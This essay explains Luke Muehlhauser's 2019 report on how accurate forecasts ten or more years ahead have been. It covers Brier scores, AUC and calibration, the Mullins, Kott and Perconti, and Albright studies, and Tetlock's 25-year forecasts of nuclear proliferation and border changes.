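# Luke Muehlhauser's "How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?" and what it means for AI scenarios

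## What the report asked and how it looked for an answer

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examines how accurately people have predicted events ten or more years ahead. Luke Muehlhauser published it on 10 October 2019 while he was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He wanted to know how far the organisation's staff should rely on such forecasts. The report is not about AI, but other writers later applied its findings to predictions of when AI will reach particular abilities.

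Open Philanthropy has practical reasons to ask how feasible long-range forecasting is. It makes grants on problems such as pandemic preparedness, where the benefit may come decades later or never. It also practises what it calls hits-based giving, which means backing many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed on a scale that makes up for the rest. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) gave both long-term investment and hits-based giving as his reasons for starting to study the history of long-range forecasting. Open Philanthropy's grant investigators were also writing their own forecasts in the internal paperwork for each grant, usually quickly and often in loose terms.

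Three years after that first post, Muehlhauser (2019) still had no accuracy figure. He concluded that "it is difficult to learn much of value" from past forecasting exercises and listed seven obstacles, including vague wording and weak incentives.

Muehlhauser could not determine whether long-range forecasters had succeeded or failed. That would have required a large stock of clear, checkable forecasts, preferably with probabilities attached, to compare with some simple rule of thumb, and he found no such stock. Anyone who wants to rely on a twenty-year forecast therefore needs a reason to trust it other than the historical record. Muehlhauser's response was to have Open Philanthropy continue making long-range forecasts with numbers attached, so that they could eventually be scored.

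### How to score a forecast

The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between when someone makes it and the date it is about. A forecast made in 1990 about the year 2000 has a horizon of ten years, the shortest that Muehlhauser counts as "long-range."

Suppose that in 1990 Ann, Ben and Cora each assign probabilities to the same twenty statements about 2000, and fourteen of the statements come true. All three have a *hit rate* of 70%, because the hit rate is the share of judged forecasts that came true, regardless of how confident the forecaster was.

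| | Probabilities given | Hit rate | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70% to all twenty | 70% | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 90% to ten (nine come true), 50% to ten (five come true) | 70% | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Cora | 90% to all twenty | 70% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Ann and Ben are perfectly calibrated. Cora gave a 90% chance to things that happened 70% of the time, a gap of 20 percentage points. Researchers often square the gap, which gives Cora a calibration score of 0.04.

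*Discrimination*, which some sources call resolution, is how well a forecaster's probabilities separate the events that happen from those that do not. Ann gave every statement the same probability, so she has no discrimination. Ben has some, because the statements he rated more likely came true more often than the rest.

The *Brier score* combines the two. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

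Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Cora loses (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on each of fourteen statements and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 on each of the other six. That adds up to 5.0, or 0.25 per statement, the same as if she had answered 50% to everything. A forecaster who knows only that 70% of events happen overall scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, as Ann does. Cora's poor calibration adds 0.04 to that, while Ben's discrimination subtracts 0.04, because his two groups of statements came true 90% and 50% of the time, each 20 points from the overall 70%.

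*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Fourteen events happened and six didn't, so there are 84 ways to pair one that happened with one that didn't. Ben ranked 45 of these pairs correctly and tied on 34, so his AUC is (45 + 17)/84, or 0.74. Muehlhauser describes AUC more loosely, as roughly how often forecasters put more than 50% on the outcome that occurred. That share can differ from the AUC. Ann was on the right side of 50% for fourteen of the twenty events, but her AUC is 0.5.

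All of these numbers should be compared with a *baseline*, a simple method that a forecaster should beat, such as predicting no change or extending a trend. If extending the trends of the 1980s would have got sixteen of the twenty statements right, fourteen is a poor result. Muehlhauser's example of a forecast too easy to be informative is that world population will exceed five billion in ten years.

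Calibration, discrimination, Brier scores and AUC all require probabilities, and old long-range forecasts rarely included them. The studies Muehlhauser could draw on therefore report hit rates, or something close to them.

### The search for a track record

Most arguments about long-range forecasting that Muehlhauser had come across were anecdotal, with believers listing old predictions that look prescient and sceptics listing embarrassing ones. A proper test would be a series of experiments in which researchers collect many kinds of forecasts, made by different methods, and wait to see which come true. For forecasts that look ten or more years ahead, each experiment would take at least ten years to give a result.

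Muehlhauser first looked for retrospective studies, in which researchers collect many old forecasts and judge them against what happened. He found a few, but all had many of the weaknesses he had listed. He then gathered old forecasting exercises that he might score himself, but soon decided that the results wouldn't justify the work. Finally, he paid the team behind the retrospective study whose methods he found most transparent to do a new study of long-range forecasts.

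That team worked at Bryce Space and Technology, a consultancy that had earlier assessed technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. In that work, forecasts looking more than ten years ahead did worse than shorter-range ones, and forecasts based on quantitative information did better than the rest. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether the same held outside technology. The resulting study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), aimed to collect at least 400 forecasts that the analysts could check. The team preregistered the study by publicly filing its plan in advance, though the final list of source documents differed slightly from the plan.

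Muehlhauser chose the documents himself after a quick skim of each, using nine criteria. Two were compulsory. The authors had to be trying to say which events were more or less likely, as opposed to sketching possible futures, and they had to look at least ten years ahead to a world somewhat different from their own. ("Vacuum cleaners will continue to exist" would not do.) The other seven were preferences. He wanted authors who:

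- expressed varying degrees of confidence;
- considered which plans made sense given their forecasts;
- showed some awareness of how hard the task was;
- knew general tools of reasoning, such as those of economics, as well as their own field;
- wrote after about 1965 and before 2007;
- put substantial effort into the work;
- addressed a demanding audience, such as a government agency.

These criteria favour serious work, so the study is much better evidence about how well careful institutions forecast than about forecasters in general. The seventeen documents included *The Limits to Growth* (1972), the first assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (1990), two NASA outlooks and a 1964 RAND Corporation report that fell just outside the preferred dates. Mullins dropped one document, the Brundtland Commission's report on sustainable development, because it only repeated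 other people's forecasts.

The remaining sixteen yielded 769 forecasts, of which 761 were specific enough to assess. The analysts could establish what had happened for 435 of these. They normally looked for two independent sources, but accepted one in 15% of cases where a single body was the authority on the data. Mullins then removed twelve outliers, all of them failures, which left 423 for the statistical analysis.

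A forecast counted as a success if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For a prediction made in 1990 about 2000, that means any time from 1997 to 2003. Of the 423 forecasts, 152 succeeded, or 36%. Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, assuming that predicted dates are spread evenly between 1 and 36 years ahead and that real events fall anywhere within 59 years. Forecasts that extended numerical trends did best, at 49%. Those based on expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, but almost all of them came from the RAND report, so the low figure may reflect that report more than the method. Muehlhauser found further problems in how the study interpreted individual forecasts, and he advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

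### Why the hit rates disagree

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) had led Muehlhauser to Bryce. It grew out of a project that covered about 300 forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reported a much more encouraging result. Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, scored 81 statements about the military technology of 2020, taken from works published between 1991 and 2000.

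While writing the report, Muehlhauser missed a third study, Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), which compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. When a reader pointed it out, he replied that it was probably a 1970s study he had tried and failed to find, and that it had several of the problems he had listed.

| Study | Horizon | What counted as success | Result |
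|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | up to 10 years | event within ±30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | same | 14% |
| Mullins | 10 years | same | 34% |
| Mullins | 11–20 years | same | 33% |
| Mullins | over 20 years | same | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 years | technology ready by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |
| Wise | predictions made 1890–1940 | fulfilled or in the process of fulfilment | under half |

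The percentages for Fye and colleagues are the ones Kott and Perconti quote. The published summary by Fye and colleagues confirms the direction of those percentages. It reports that only the forecasting method and the time horizon, out of nine attributes tested, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

The same firm, using the same 30% rule, found a steep drop beyond ten years in one study and no drop in the other. Subject matter does not explain the difference, because the technology forecasts in Mullins, all with horizons of ten years or more, succeeded 37% of the time. The rule itself may explain part of it, because the margin grows with the horizon. A ten-year forecast can be off by three years either way, while a thirty-year forecast can be off by nine, which gives it an eighteen-year window. Most of Mullins's forecasts looked more than twenty years ahead, while Fye and colleagues,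 according to Kott and Perconti, had excluded such forecasts as outliers. This does not explain the gap between 14% and 33% at intermediate horizons, which most likely comes from the choice of documents.

Kott and Perconti used a different rule. They counted a technology as available if, by 2020, any technologically advanced country had tested and qualified a working system, or if someone was selling it or using it even experimentally. Suppose a forecast made in 1990 said that a certain weapon would arrive in 2020. If it arrived in 2005, the forecast would be a success for Kott and Perconti but a failure under the 30% rule, whose window runs from 2011 to 2029. If it arrived in 2027, the forecast would be a failure for Kott and Perconti but a success under the 30% rule. Mullins's results give some idea of how much the timing requirement matters. Of the 423 events in that study, 236 (56%) had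 happened at some time, while 36% had happened on schedule. Similarly, Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

Kott and Perconti were also generous in discarding statements too vague to assess. They removed qualifiers such as "it is possible, if research goes well" and treated the statements as flat predictions, which could hurt a cautious forecaster as easily as help one. Ten senior Army scientists then scored the statements from 0 to 1, with four to ten scoring each one. Kott and Perconti settled disagreements by giving extra weight to the scientists who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76, while 81% of statements scored at least 0.5 and 89% pointed to a line of research still active and promising. The choice of measure therefore moves the result by thirteen points. The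 subject made a bigger difference, with forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaging 0.87 and forecasts about weapons, vehicles and protection averaging 0.65.

Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that arrived without anyone on their list predicting them, which they consider a deeper limitation. A forecaster could score well on such a test and still miss the most important development.

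Wise's study is even harder to compare with the others, because a prediction "in the process of fulfilment" would count as a failure under a strict deadline. Some comparisons within the study are more useful than its overall figure. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and specific expertise was unrelated to it. Predictions about the effects of a technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

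None of these results comes with a baseline to show how hard the forecasts were. Fye and colleagues and Mullins compared theirs with random guessing, but Muehlhauser did not find the comparisons convincing. Kott and Perconti compared theirs only with the hit rates of other studies. One of their 81 statements, from a book published in 2000, is that a drone will carry a laser designator, a device that marks targets for guided weapons. It gets the same credit as a bolder prediction that took more foresight would.

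## Seven obstacles to judging an old forecast

Every hit rate depends on a judge who decided, for each forecast, what the forecaster meant and what then happened. In the Open Philanthropy report, Muehlhauser lists seven obstacles to learning from such judgments. Two of them, vague wording and missing data, can prevent the judge from reaching a verdict. The other five limit what anyone can learn from the verdicts.

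### Vague wording and missing data

A judge needs a forecast that could clearly turn out to be wrong. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check against that year's measurement. In 1964 the RAND Corporation's panel of experts expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but no measurement can settle whether such machines had arrived by then. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess.

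The analysts on the Mullins study had to choose a definition, and decided that a high-IQ machine was one that could start and finish complex tasks "unbidden by humans". They found none as of 2018 and recorded the forecast as a failure. A judge who preferred the chess test would have recorded a success, since a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

The RAND panel made a more precise forecast in the same report. It predicted that a machine able to understand a standard IQ test printed in English and score above 150 would be available between 1984 and 2000. The analysts needed little interpretation to mark this forecast as a failure. Even so, their evidence came from a program that answered verbal questions from a graduate admissions test, and its results had been converted to an IQ scale.

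Sometimes the verdict depends entirely on how the analyst interprets the forecast. The panel also expected "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000. Because the panel had made other bold predictions, such as a landing on Mars, the analyst took this to mean a universal vaccine and judged the forecast a failure, since none exists. If the panel meant a vaccine against several diseases at once, the analyst's notes say one arrived in 2002 or earlier, and 2002 would have counted as a success under the study's 30% rule. If it meant vaccines against single diseases, those had existed since the early 1900s.

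Mullins's team tried to interpret forecasts consistently by using a dictionary in which "significant" growth meant more than 15% and "soon" meant one to five years. That helps analysts agree, but it can't show what a forecaster meant. The team graded 41% of the forecasts it verified as needing moderate or heavy interpretation and 22% as needing none.

Muehlhauser's solution for vague forecasts is to name judges in advance. The forecaster writes down the vague statement, adds the reasoning behind it and examples of what would and wouldn't count, and chooses a person or panel to rule on it on a set date. The forecaster then predicts the ruling. His example is a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about whether either of two groups would produce fairly convincing evidence by the end of 2018 that their "low-energy nuclear reaction" devices gave off substantial excess heat. Huw Price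 and Carl Shulman would decide whether the evidence was convincing. If they disagreed, three named physicists would vote.

This makes almost any forecast precise, but the forecaster has to predict both the technology and the judges' behavior, including whether they will still be willing and able to rule. That is a serious problem over several decades, since the members of a panel named in 1964 would have had to stay alive and interested until 2000. Muehlhauser adds that the method is often too expensive.

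Precise wording is also of little use if nobody kept the relevant records. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000. It was unclear where a city ends, and Mullins's analysts found two sources with figures for some years but not for 2000, so they had to guess from the trend. For a 1967 forecast about Americans aged 14 and over, one of their sources covered only those aged 15 and over. Other forecasts concerned the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, which broke up before the forecasts came due.

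Forecasters can reduce this problem by naming a data source in advance, and preferably a substitute in case the first disappears. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the best-known studies of expert political forecasts, named the CIA Factbook as the source for a question about weapons of mass destruction.

Missing data may also make the remaining sample misleading. Mullins's team verified 435 of 761 forecasts and left out the other 326 for lack of time or reliable information. Of the verified forecasts, 152 succeeded. If all the missing forecasts had failed, the overall hit rate would be 20%. If they had all succeeded, it would be 63%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the study doesn't show whether hard-to-check forecasts do better or worse than the others.

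### Unstated confidence: the case of *The Year 2000*

A judge who wants to know whether forecasters were overconfident needs to know how confident they were. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to futurology, and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they called "very likely" by the end of the century. They gave no probability for any single item.

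Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked the list. Eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 3 meaning that it might still happen. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The pervasive use of computers in business was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation lasting months or years was among the worst. The experts disagreed most about vaguely worded forecasts, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

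The same 45% can be a respectable result or a terrible one. Suppose Kahn and Wiener had given every item a 90% chance. Their Brier score would have been:

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.0045 + 0.4455 = 0.45

If they had said 45% throughout, it would have been:

0.45 × (0.45 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.45 − 0)² = 0.136 + 0.111 ≈ 0.25

Lower Brier scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. If Kahn and Wiener had assigned 90% confidence to their forecasts, they would have scored much worse than that.

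They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion giving it "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." Muehlhauser considers two readings. They may have expected 90–95 of the hundred innovations to arrive, or they may have thought that 90–95 of them each had a great likelihood of arriving, which could mean a probability anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

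Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener probably expected nearly all of the hundred innovations to happen, because their book follows them with a shorter list of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described these as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five," which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they considered each of the hundred innovations likelier than any of these, they must have given each one a chance above 83%.

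| Chance given to all 100 innovations | Brier score if 45 arrived |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45 |
| 83% | 0.39 |
| 65% | 0.29 |
| 45% | 0.25 |

Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were "hugely overconfident". He cites a review in which untrained people who said they were 90% sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question were right 70–80% of the time. His argument from the shorter list is not conclusive, since Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that its items were less likely on the whole. His conclusion holds without that argument, though, because even an average confidence of 65% would have been 20 points too high.

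In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, draws a different lesson from the same 45%. He agrees that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks they were able to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. In his view, people often get 40–50% of such predictions right but present them with far too much certainty, partly because few people in the past put numbers on their uncertainty.

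The distinction is sound. A reader in 1967 could have corrected the overconfidence by treating every "very likely" as an even chance, and would still have had the list. The list's value depends instead on how many of the hundred items an ordinary well-informed person would have expected.

Forecasters can avoid leaving their confidence unstated by writing down a probability, and words are a poor substitute. Muehlhauser repeats a story that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the planned 1961 invasion of Cuba a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but nobody told President Kennedy that. When an old document called an event "likely" or said it would "probably" happen, Mullins's analysts treated that as a prediction that it would occur. A forecaster who used "probably" for events with a 65% chance, and judged those chances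 perfectly, would therefore have been marked wrong 35% of the time.

### Easy questions and weak incentives

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything of interest. For example, someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin will be well calibrated. Similarly, people who forecast sports or the weather may get better Brier scores than people who forecast rare disasters simply because they have more data. To separate skill from easy questions, a judge needs a baseline. Muehlhauser suggests using a poll of broadly educated people taken when the forecasts were made, or simply extending past trends.

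Nobody seems to have taken such a poll about Kahn and Wiener's list, which makes the most striking result in Albright hard to interpret. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright attributes this to computing and communication technologies already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. If so, someone who merely extended those trends might have done as well as Kahn and Wiener, and the 80% would reflect how predictable computing was more than their skill.

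It is easier to compare a forecaster with random guessing when the forecaster chooses from a fixed set of answers. Tetlock's questions had options that covered every possibility without overlapping, so a "dart-throwing chimp" would be right half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. Old long-range forecasts rarely came with such options.

Karnofsky tried to get around the missing baseline by having predictions graded for difficulty. At his request, a research group called Arb scored the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb graded the difficulty of each prediction from 1, for something people generally knew already, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. Among predictions looking at least thirty years ahead, Asimov got 44% right overall and 48% of the difficult ones (grades 4 and 5). Heinlein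 got 32% right overall but only one of seventeen difficult ones. Difficulty clearly matters, but Arb's graders were guessing, decades later, what had once seemed obvious. Karnofsky says that there is no clear numerical benchmark for a good record and that readers have to look at the predictions and judge for themselves.

The forecasters also may not have been trying very hard to be right. Many of the exercises Muehlhauser found seem to have had no concrete plan for checking the results. As far as he could tell, neither the original teams nor their funders ever checked even the most prominent ones. Kahn and Wiener even denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future in their book. A poor record from forecasters who never expected to be checked is weak evidence of how well people could forecast if they did expect it.

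The obvious fix is to set a date for scoring and have several people or teams compete on the same questions. But some scoring rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, and the penalty is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Saying 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Saying 100% gives 0.30, so overstating lowers the expected penalty. If the penalty is the squared difference, as in the Brier score, saying 70% gives 0.21 and saying 100% gives 0.30, so the honest forecast has the lower expected penalty. Statisticians call a rule that rewards honesty a proper scoring rule. Muehlhauser found that some studies that planned to check their forecasts hadn't used one.

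### What caused the accuracy, and whether it carries over

Even if a study overcomes these obstacles and finds that one method beat another, the method may not be the reason. In Mullins, forecasts that extended numerical trends did much better than expert opinion, but they came from only three documents. A NASA outlook on space technology got 68% of its verified forecasts right, a United Nations study of urban and rural population got 42.5%, and a UN report on agriculture got 20%. Accuracy varied more among these three documents than between trend extension and expert opinion. Subject, authors and method all varied together, and the team could not build a statistical model that predicted accuracy from such attributes.

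If researchers gave many forecasters the same questions and randomly assigned each one a method, they could attribute a difference in accuracy to the method. They can't do this for forecasts that were made in 1967.

The seventh obstacle is that even a perfect study might not apply to one's own forecasts, because its forecasters and questions might be too different. Muehlhauser illustrates this by comparing Tetlock's long-running study of expert political judgment with Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its grants. Tetlock's experts answered questions such as whether a country's defence spending, as a share of government expenditure, would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten years. Tetlock chose questions that a judge could settle without controversy and that a forecaster could answer by starting from a base rate, meaning how often similar things had happened before. Grant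 investigators often have no clear base rate, and some of their forecasts concern events that have never happened.

That suggests the grantmaker should expect to be less accurate, but other differences suggest the opposite. Many of its staff know Tetlock's findings and have done several hours of calibration training, which few if any of his experts probably had. Some grants depend on stable long-run trends continuing, which may be easier to predict than who will hold a parliamentary majority two elections from now. The incentives are also hard to compare. Tetlock's experts knew he would score them, but anonymously. The grantmaker's staff forecast under their names in front of colleagues, but forecasting is a small part of their job.

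Muehlhauser doesn't claim to know the net effect of these differences, and he warns against using them as an excuse to ignore good studies. An organisation can fully solve the problem only by scoring its own forecasts over many years.

### How one study ran into several obstacles at once

The commissioned study by Mullins faced most of these problems, and the team created another by treating every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. That works for "the first working fusion plant will open in 2000", but many forecasters were describing what the world would be like in a given year.

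In 1975 NASA forecast that in 1985 the ground stations for communicating with deep space would consist of two 64-metre antennas and one 26-metre antenna at Goldstone, Madrid and Canberra. The analysts concluded that this arrangement already existed in 1972, three years before the forecast. They marked the forecast as fully realised in 1985 but also as a failure, because the arrangement had to appear for the first time within three years of 1985 and by their reckoning it was thirteen years early.

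Muehlhauser rightly presents this as a case where the timing rule gives a strange answer. The more natural reading is also open to doubt, because the arrangement may no longer have existed in 1985. According to the evidence cited in the spreadsheet entry, engineers enlarged a 26-metre antenna at Madrid to 34 metres in 1980. It is also unclear whether NASA meant three antennas in total or three at each site. Depending on how one settles these points, the forecast was right, wrong because the arrangement came too early, or wrong because it had changed.

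A cleaner case is a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, so the forecast was 3.3 percentage points too low. Most people would call that close, and the analysts marked it "mostly realized". But they scored it by when employment first reached the predicted level, which was in 1985. With a horizon of twelve years, the 30% rule allowed 3.6 years either way, which they rounded to a window from 1986 to 1994, so the forecast failed by one year.

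The rule makes it harder for forecasts of slowly changing quantities to pass. Between 1985 and 1990 the employment rate rose by about 0.7 points a year, so an error of 3.3 points counted as an error of roughly five years. If the rate had been rising by three points a year, the same error would have counted as about one year, and the forecast would have passed.

Other forecasts benefited from the rule. In 1977 an international energy workshop forecast that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. The analysts scored this as a success with a timing error of zero, even though they state in an appendix to their report that the data contained no negative forecasts. Fusion had not been a significant source in any earlier year either, so there was no event to assign a date to. The study's comparison with random guessing requires both a predicted date and an actual date,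 so it doesn't apply to forecasts like this.

The rule counted some good forecasts as wrong and made others almost certain to count as right, so we can't tell whether the study's overall hit rate is too low or too high. The forecasts may still be useful. Muehlhauser suggests that someone could judge them again by other methods, and the team's spreadsheets list the evidence for each verdict.

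## What expert forecasts show over five to twenty-five years

Muehlhauser thinks Tetlock's two large forecasting projects came closest to avoiding the seven obstacles. This was a major reason Open Philanthropy studied and helped fund Tetlock's work.

By 2019, neither Expert Political Judgment nor the Good Judgment Project had produced much evidence about horizons of ten years or more. Expert Political Judgment included questions with horizons of 1 to 25 years, but when Tetlock published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Most questions in the later Good Judgment Project were about events one to six months away.

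### Does accuracy fall to chance after five years?

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of experts in the first project "declined toward chance five years out." The 2005 scores, which Muehlhauser reprints in a footnote to the Open Philanthropy report, don't support the conclusion that experts were merely guessing by the fifth year.

| Forecasts | Calibration score | Typical gap | Discrimination score | Variation predicted |
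|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | .023 | 15 points | .027 | 16% |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years | .026 | 16 points | .021 | 13% |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years | .024 | 15 points | .023 | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years | .020 | 14 points | .021 | 13% |

The typical gap is the square root of the calibration score. The last column uses Tetlock's rule that a discrimination score of .01 means predicting about 6% of the variation in outcomes.

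Guessing would give a discrimination score of about zero. The experts' score fell by about a fifth, from .027 to .021, and their calibration hardly changed. The non-experts' calibration improved. Muehlhauser writes that the differences were smaller than he had assumed when he first heard the claim.

Even one or two years ahead, though, the experts in the table predicted only about a sixth of the variation, so their accuracy could not fall much further. At the longer horizon, they discriminated no better than the non-experts and were slightly worse calibrated.

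### The Good Judgment Project curve

Muehlhauser found a further clue in an unpublished report from the Good Judgment Project to IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The report charts forecasters' accuracy, measured by AUC, against the number of days left before a question closed. At about 375 days, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance. "Superforecasters", the project's name for its most accurate participants, did substantially better than chance at 375 days, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Both groups were almost always right just before the questions closed.

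Muehlhauser then asks how quickly the superforecasters' accuracy would have declined over much longer horizons. He says we can't know, but that the chart is at least compatible with "fairly slowly." He is right to be cautious, because ten years is almost ten times the longest horizon he describes, and the chart is also compatible with accuracy that holds up for a year and then collapses.

Several readers objected that the slope depends on the questions. The curve would be high and flat if every question were about whether the Sun will still exist on a certain date, and low and flat if every question were about a coin toss. The project's curve therefore describes how quickly useful information arrived about one set of mostly political questions.

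Another reader pointed out that questions about whether something will happen by a given date get easier as the date approaches, even if forecasters get no better at seeing ahead. Suppose that each of many possible events has a steady 30% risk of happening within a year. A forecaster who knows only this starts by saying 30% for all of them, which gives an AUC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.21. With one month left, about 28% of the events have already happened. The forecaster gives those 100% and the rest 3%, which is their chance of happening in the remaining month (1 − 0.7^(1/12) ≈ 0.03). The AUC rises to about 0.96 and the Brier score falls to 0.02.

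That could account for much of the ordinary forecasters' improvement from chance to near-perfection, but it can't explain why the superforecasters did no better at 125 days than at 375, when the shorter window should have helped them. This may be because the two results come from different questions. Few of the project's questions stayed open for more than a year, and if those few were easier than the rest, they would hide a decline in accuracy at longer range.

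A third reader suggested a way to avoid waiting decades for results. If forecasters are well calibrated, the spread of their probabilities shows their discrimination, meaning how well they can tell likely events from unlikely ones, as soon as they answer. Researchers could test calibration on short-range questions, if necessary with the same weak incentives that long-range questions have, and then judge long-range skill from the spread of the long-range probabilities.

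This depends heavily on the assumption that calibration carries over from short-range questions to long-range ones. Suppose a forecaster says 90% for half of a set of 25-year questions and 10% for the other half. With perfect calibration, the expected Brier score is 0.09. If the events rated at 90% happen 70% of the time, and those rated at 10% happen 30% of the time, the score is 0.25, the same as answering 50% to everything. The 2005 results offer some support for this assumption, since the experts' typical gap grew by only one point, but those results extend only a few years.

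### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years later

Muehlhauser expected most of Tetlock's 25-year forecasts to come due by 2022, and he pressed Tetlock to analyse them. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the resulting study, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, online in 2023 and in print in 2024. They thank Muehlhauser for his "prodding and support" and say the article might never have existed without him. Open Philanthropy was one of the funders.

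The forecasts come from small side exercises. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered the same question for a slightly different list of 21. They also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change, through secession or through a boundary change that at least one other state recognised. Four people in the 1988 group and eleven in the 1997 group counted as nuclear specialists because of their careers or publications, and nine in the 1997 group counted as border specialists. The others were well-educated generalists. Everyone spent about a minute on each country.

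Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters what they call a sporting chance. They compared the forecasts with two simple baselines. One gives every change a probability of zero. The other gives every change a probability equal to the rate at which such changes occurred, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997.

| Subject and horizon | Changes that occurred | Brier: "no change" | Brier: true frequency | Brier: generalists | Brier: specialists |
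|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | .02 | .02 | .03 | .02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | .10 | .09 | .06 | .03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | .12 | .10 | .08 | .05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | .10 | .09 | .06 | .06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | .13 | .11 | .07 | .07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | .23 | .17 | .15 | .15 |

The Brier scores get worse over longer periods partly because more changes occur, which makes the baselines worse too. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists still had about half the error of the better baseline. On borders, both groups' errors were a third lower than the better baseline's at five years but only slightly lower at 25.

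AUC makes the horizons easier to compare. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their reply to three commentaries, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report that the nuclear specialists' AUC fell only from .98 at five years to .97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from .93 to .89. On borders, accuracy fell from .86 to .75, and specialists had no advantage. "Meliorism" is their name for the view that only some long-range questions are predictable.

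This is the best evidence that people can forecast some political events 25 years ahead. It is much weaker than an AUC of .97 suggests, because only three countries on the nuclear lists later declared themselves nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues count five events at 25 years because the 1988 and 1997 groups both answered questions about Pakistan and North Korea. The only event at five years was Pakistan's tests. They say that a decision-maker who acted whenever a specialist gave a probability of 30% or more would have caught 82% of five-year proliferation events. The 82% comes from the 1997 group, in which nine of the eleven specialists gave Pakistan a probability of at least 30%.

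A forecaster could also get a high AUC without much insight. Besides the three future nuclear powers, Iran and Iraq were the only non-nuclear countries to which specialists gave an average 25-year probability above 10%. Someone who rated these five countries as equally likely, and all others as less likely, would have an AUC of about .95 on either list, despite being unable to tell Pakistan from Iraq. The real figures aren't directly comparable, because they pool people who used the probability scale differently. Still, a large part of the task was to recognise that countries like Sweden and Brazil were not serious candidates.

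Tetlock and colleagues accept that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history." They reply that specialists also beat generalists when only the harder cases are counted, whether those are just the three countries that acquired nuclear weapons or also include Iran and other closely watched states.

| Country | Specialists | Generalists | Declared nuclear power? |
|---|---|---|---|
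| India | 75% | 54% | yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | no |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | no |

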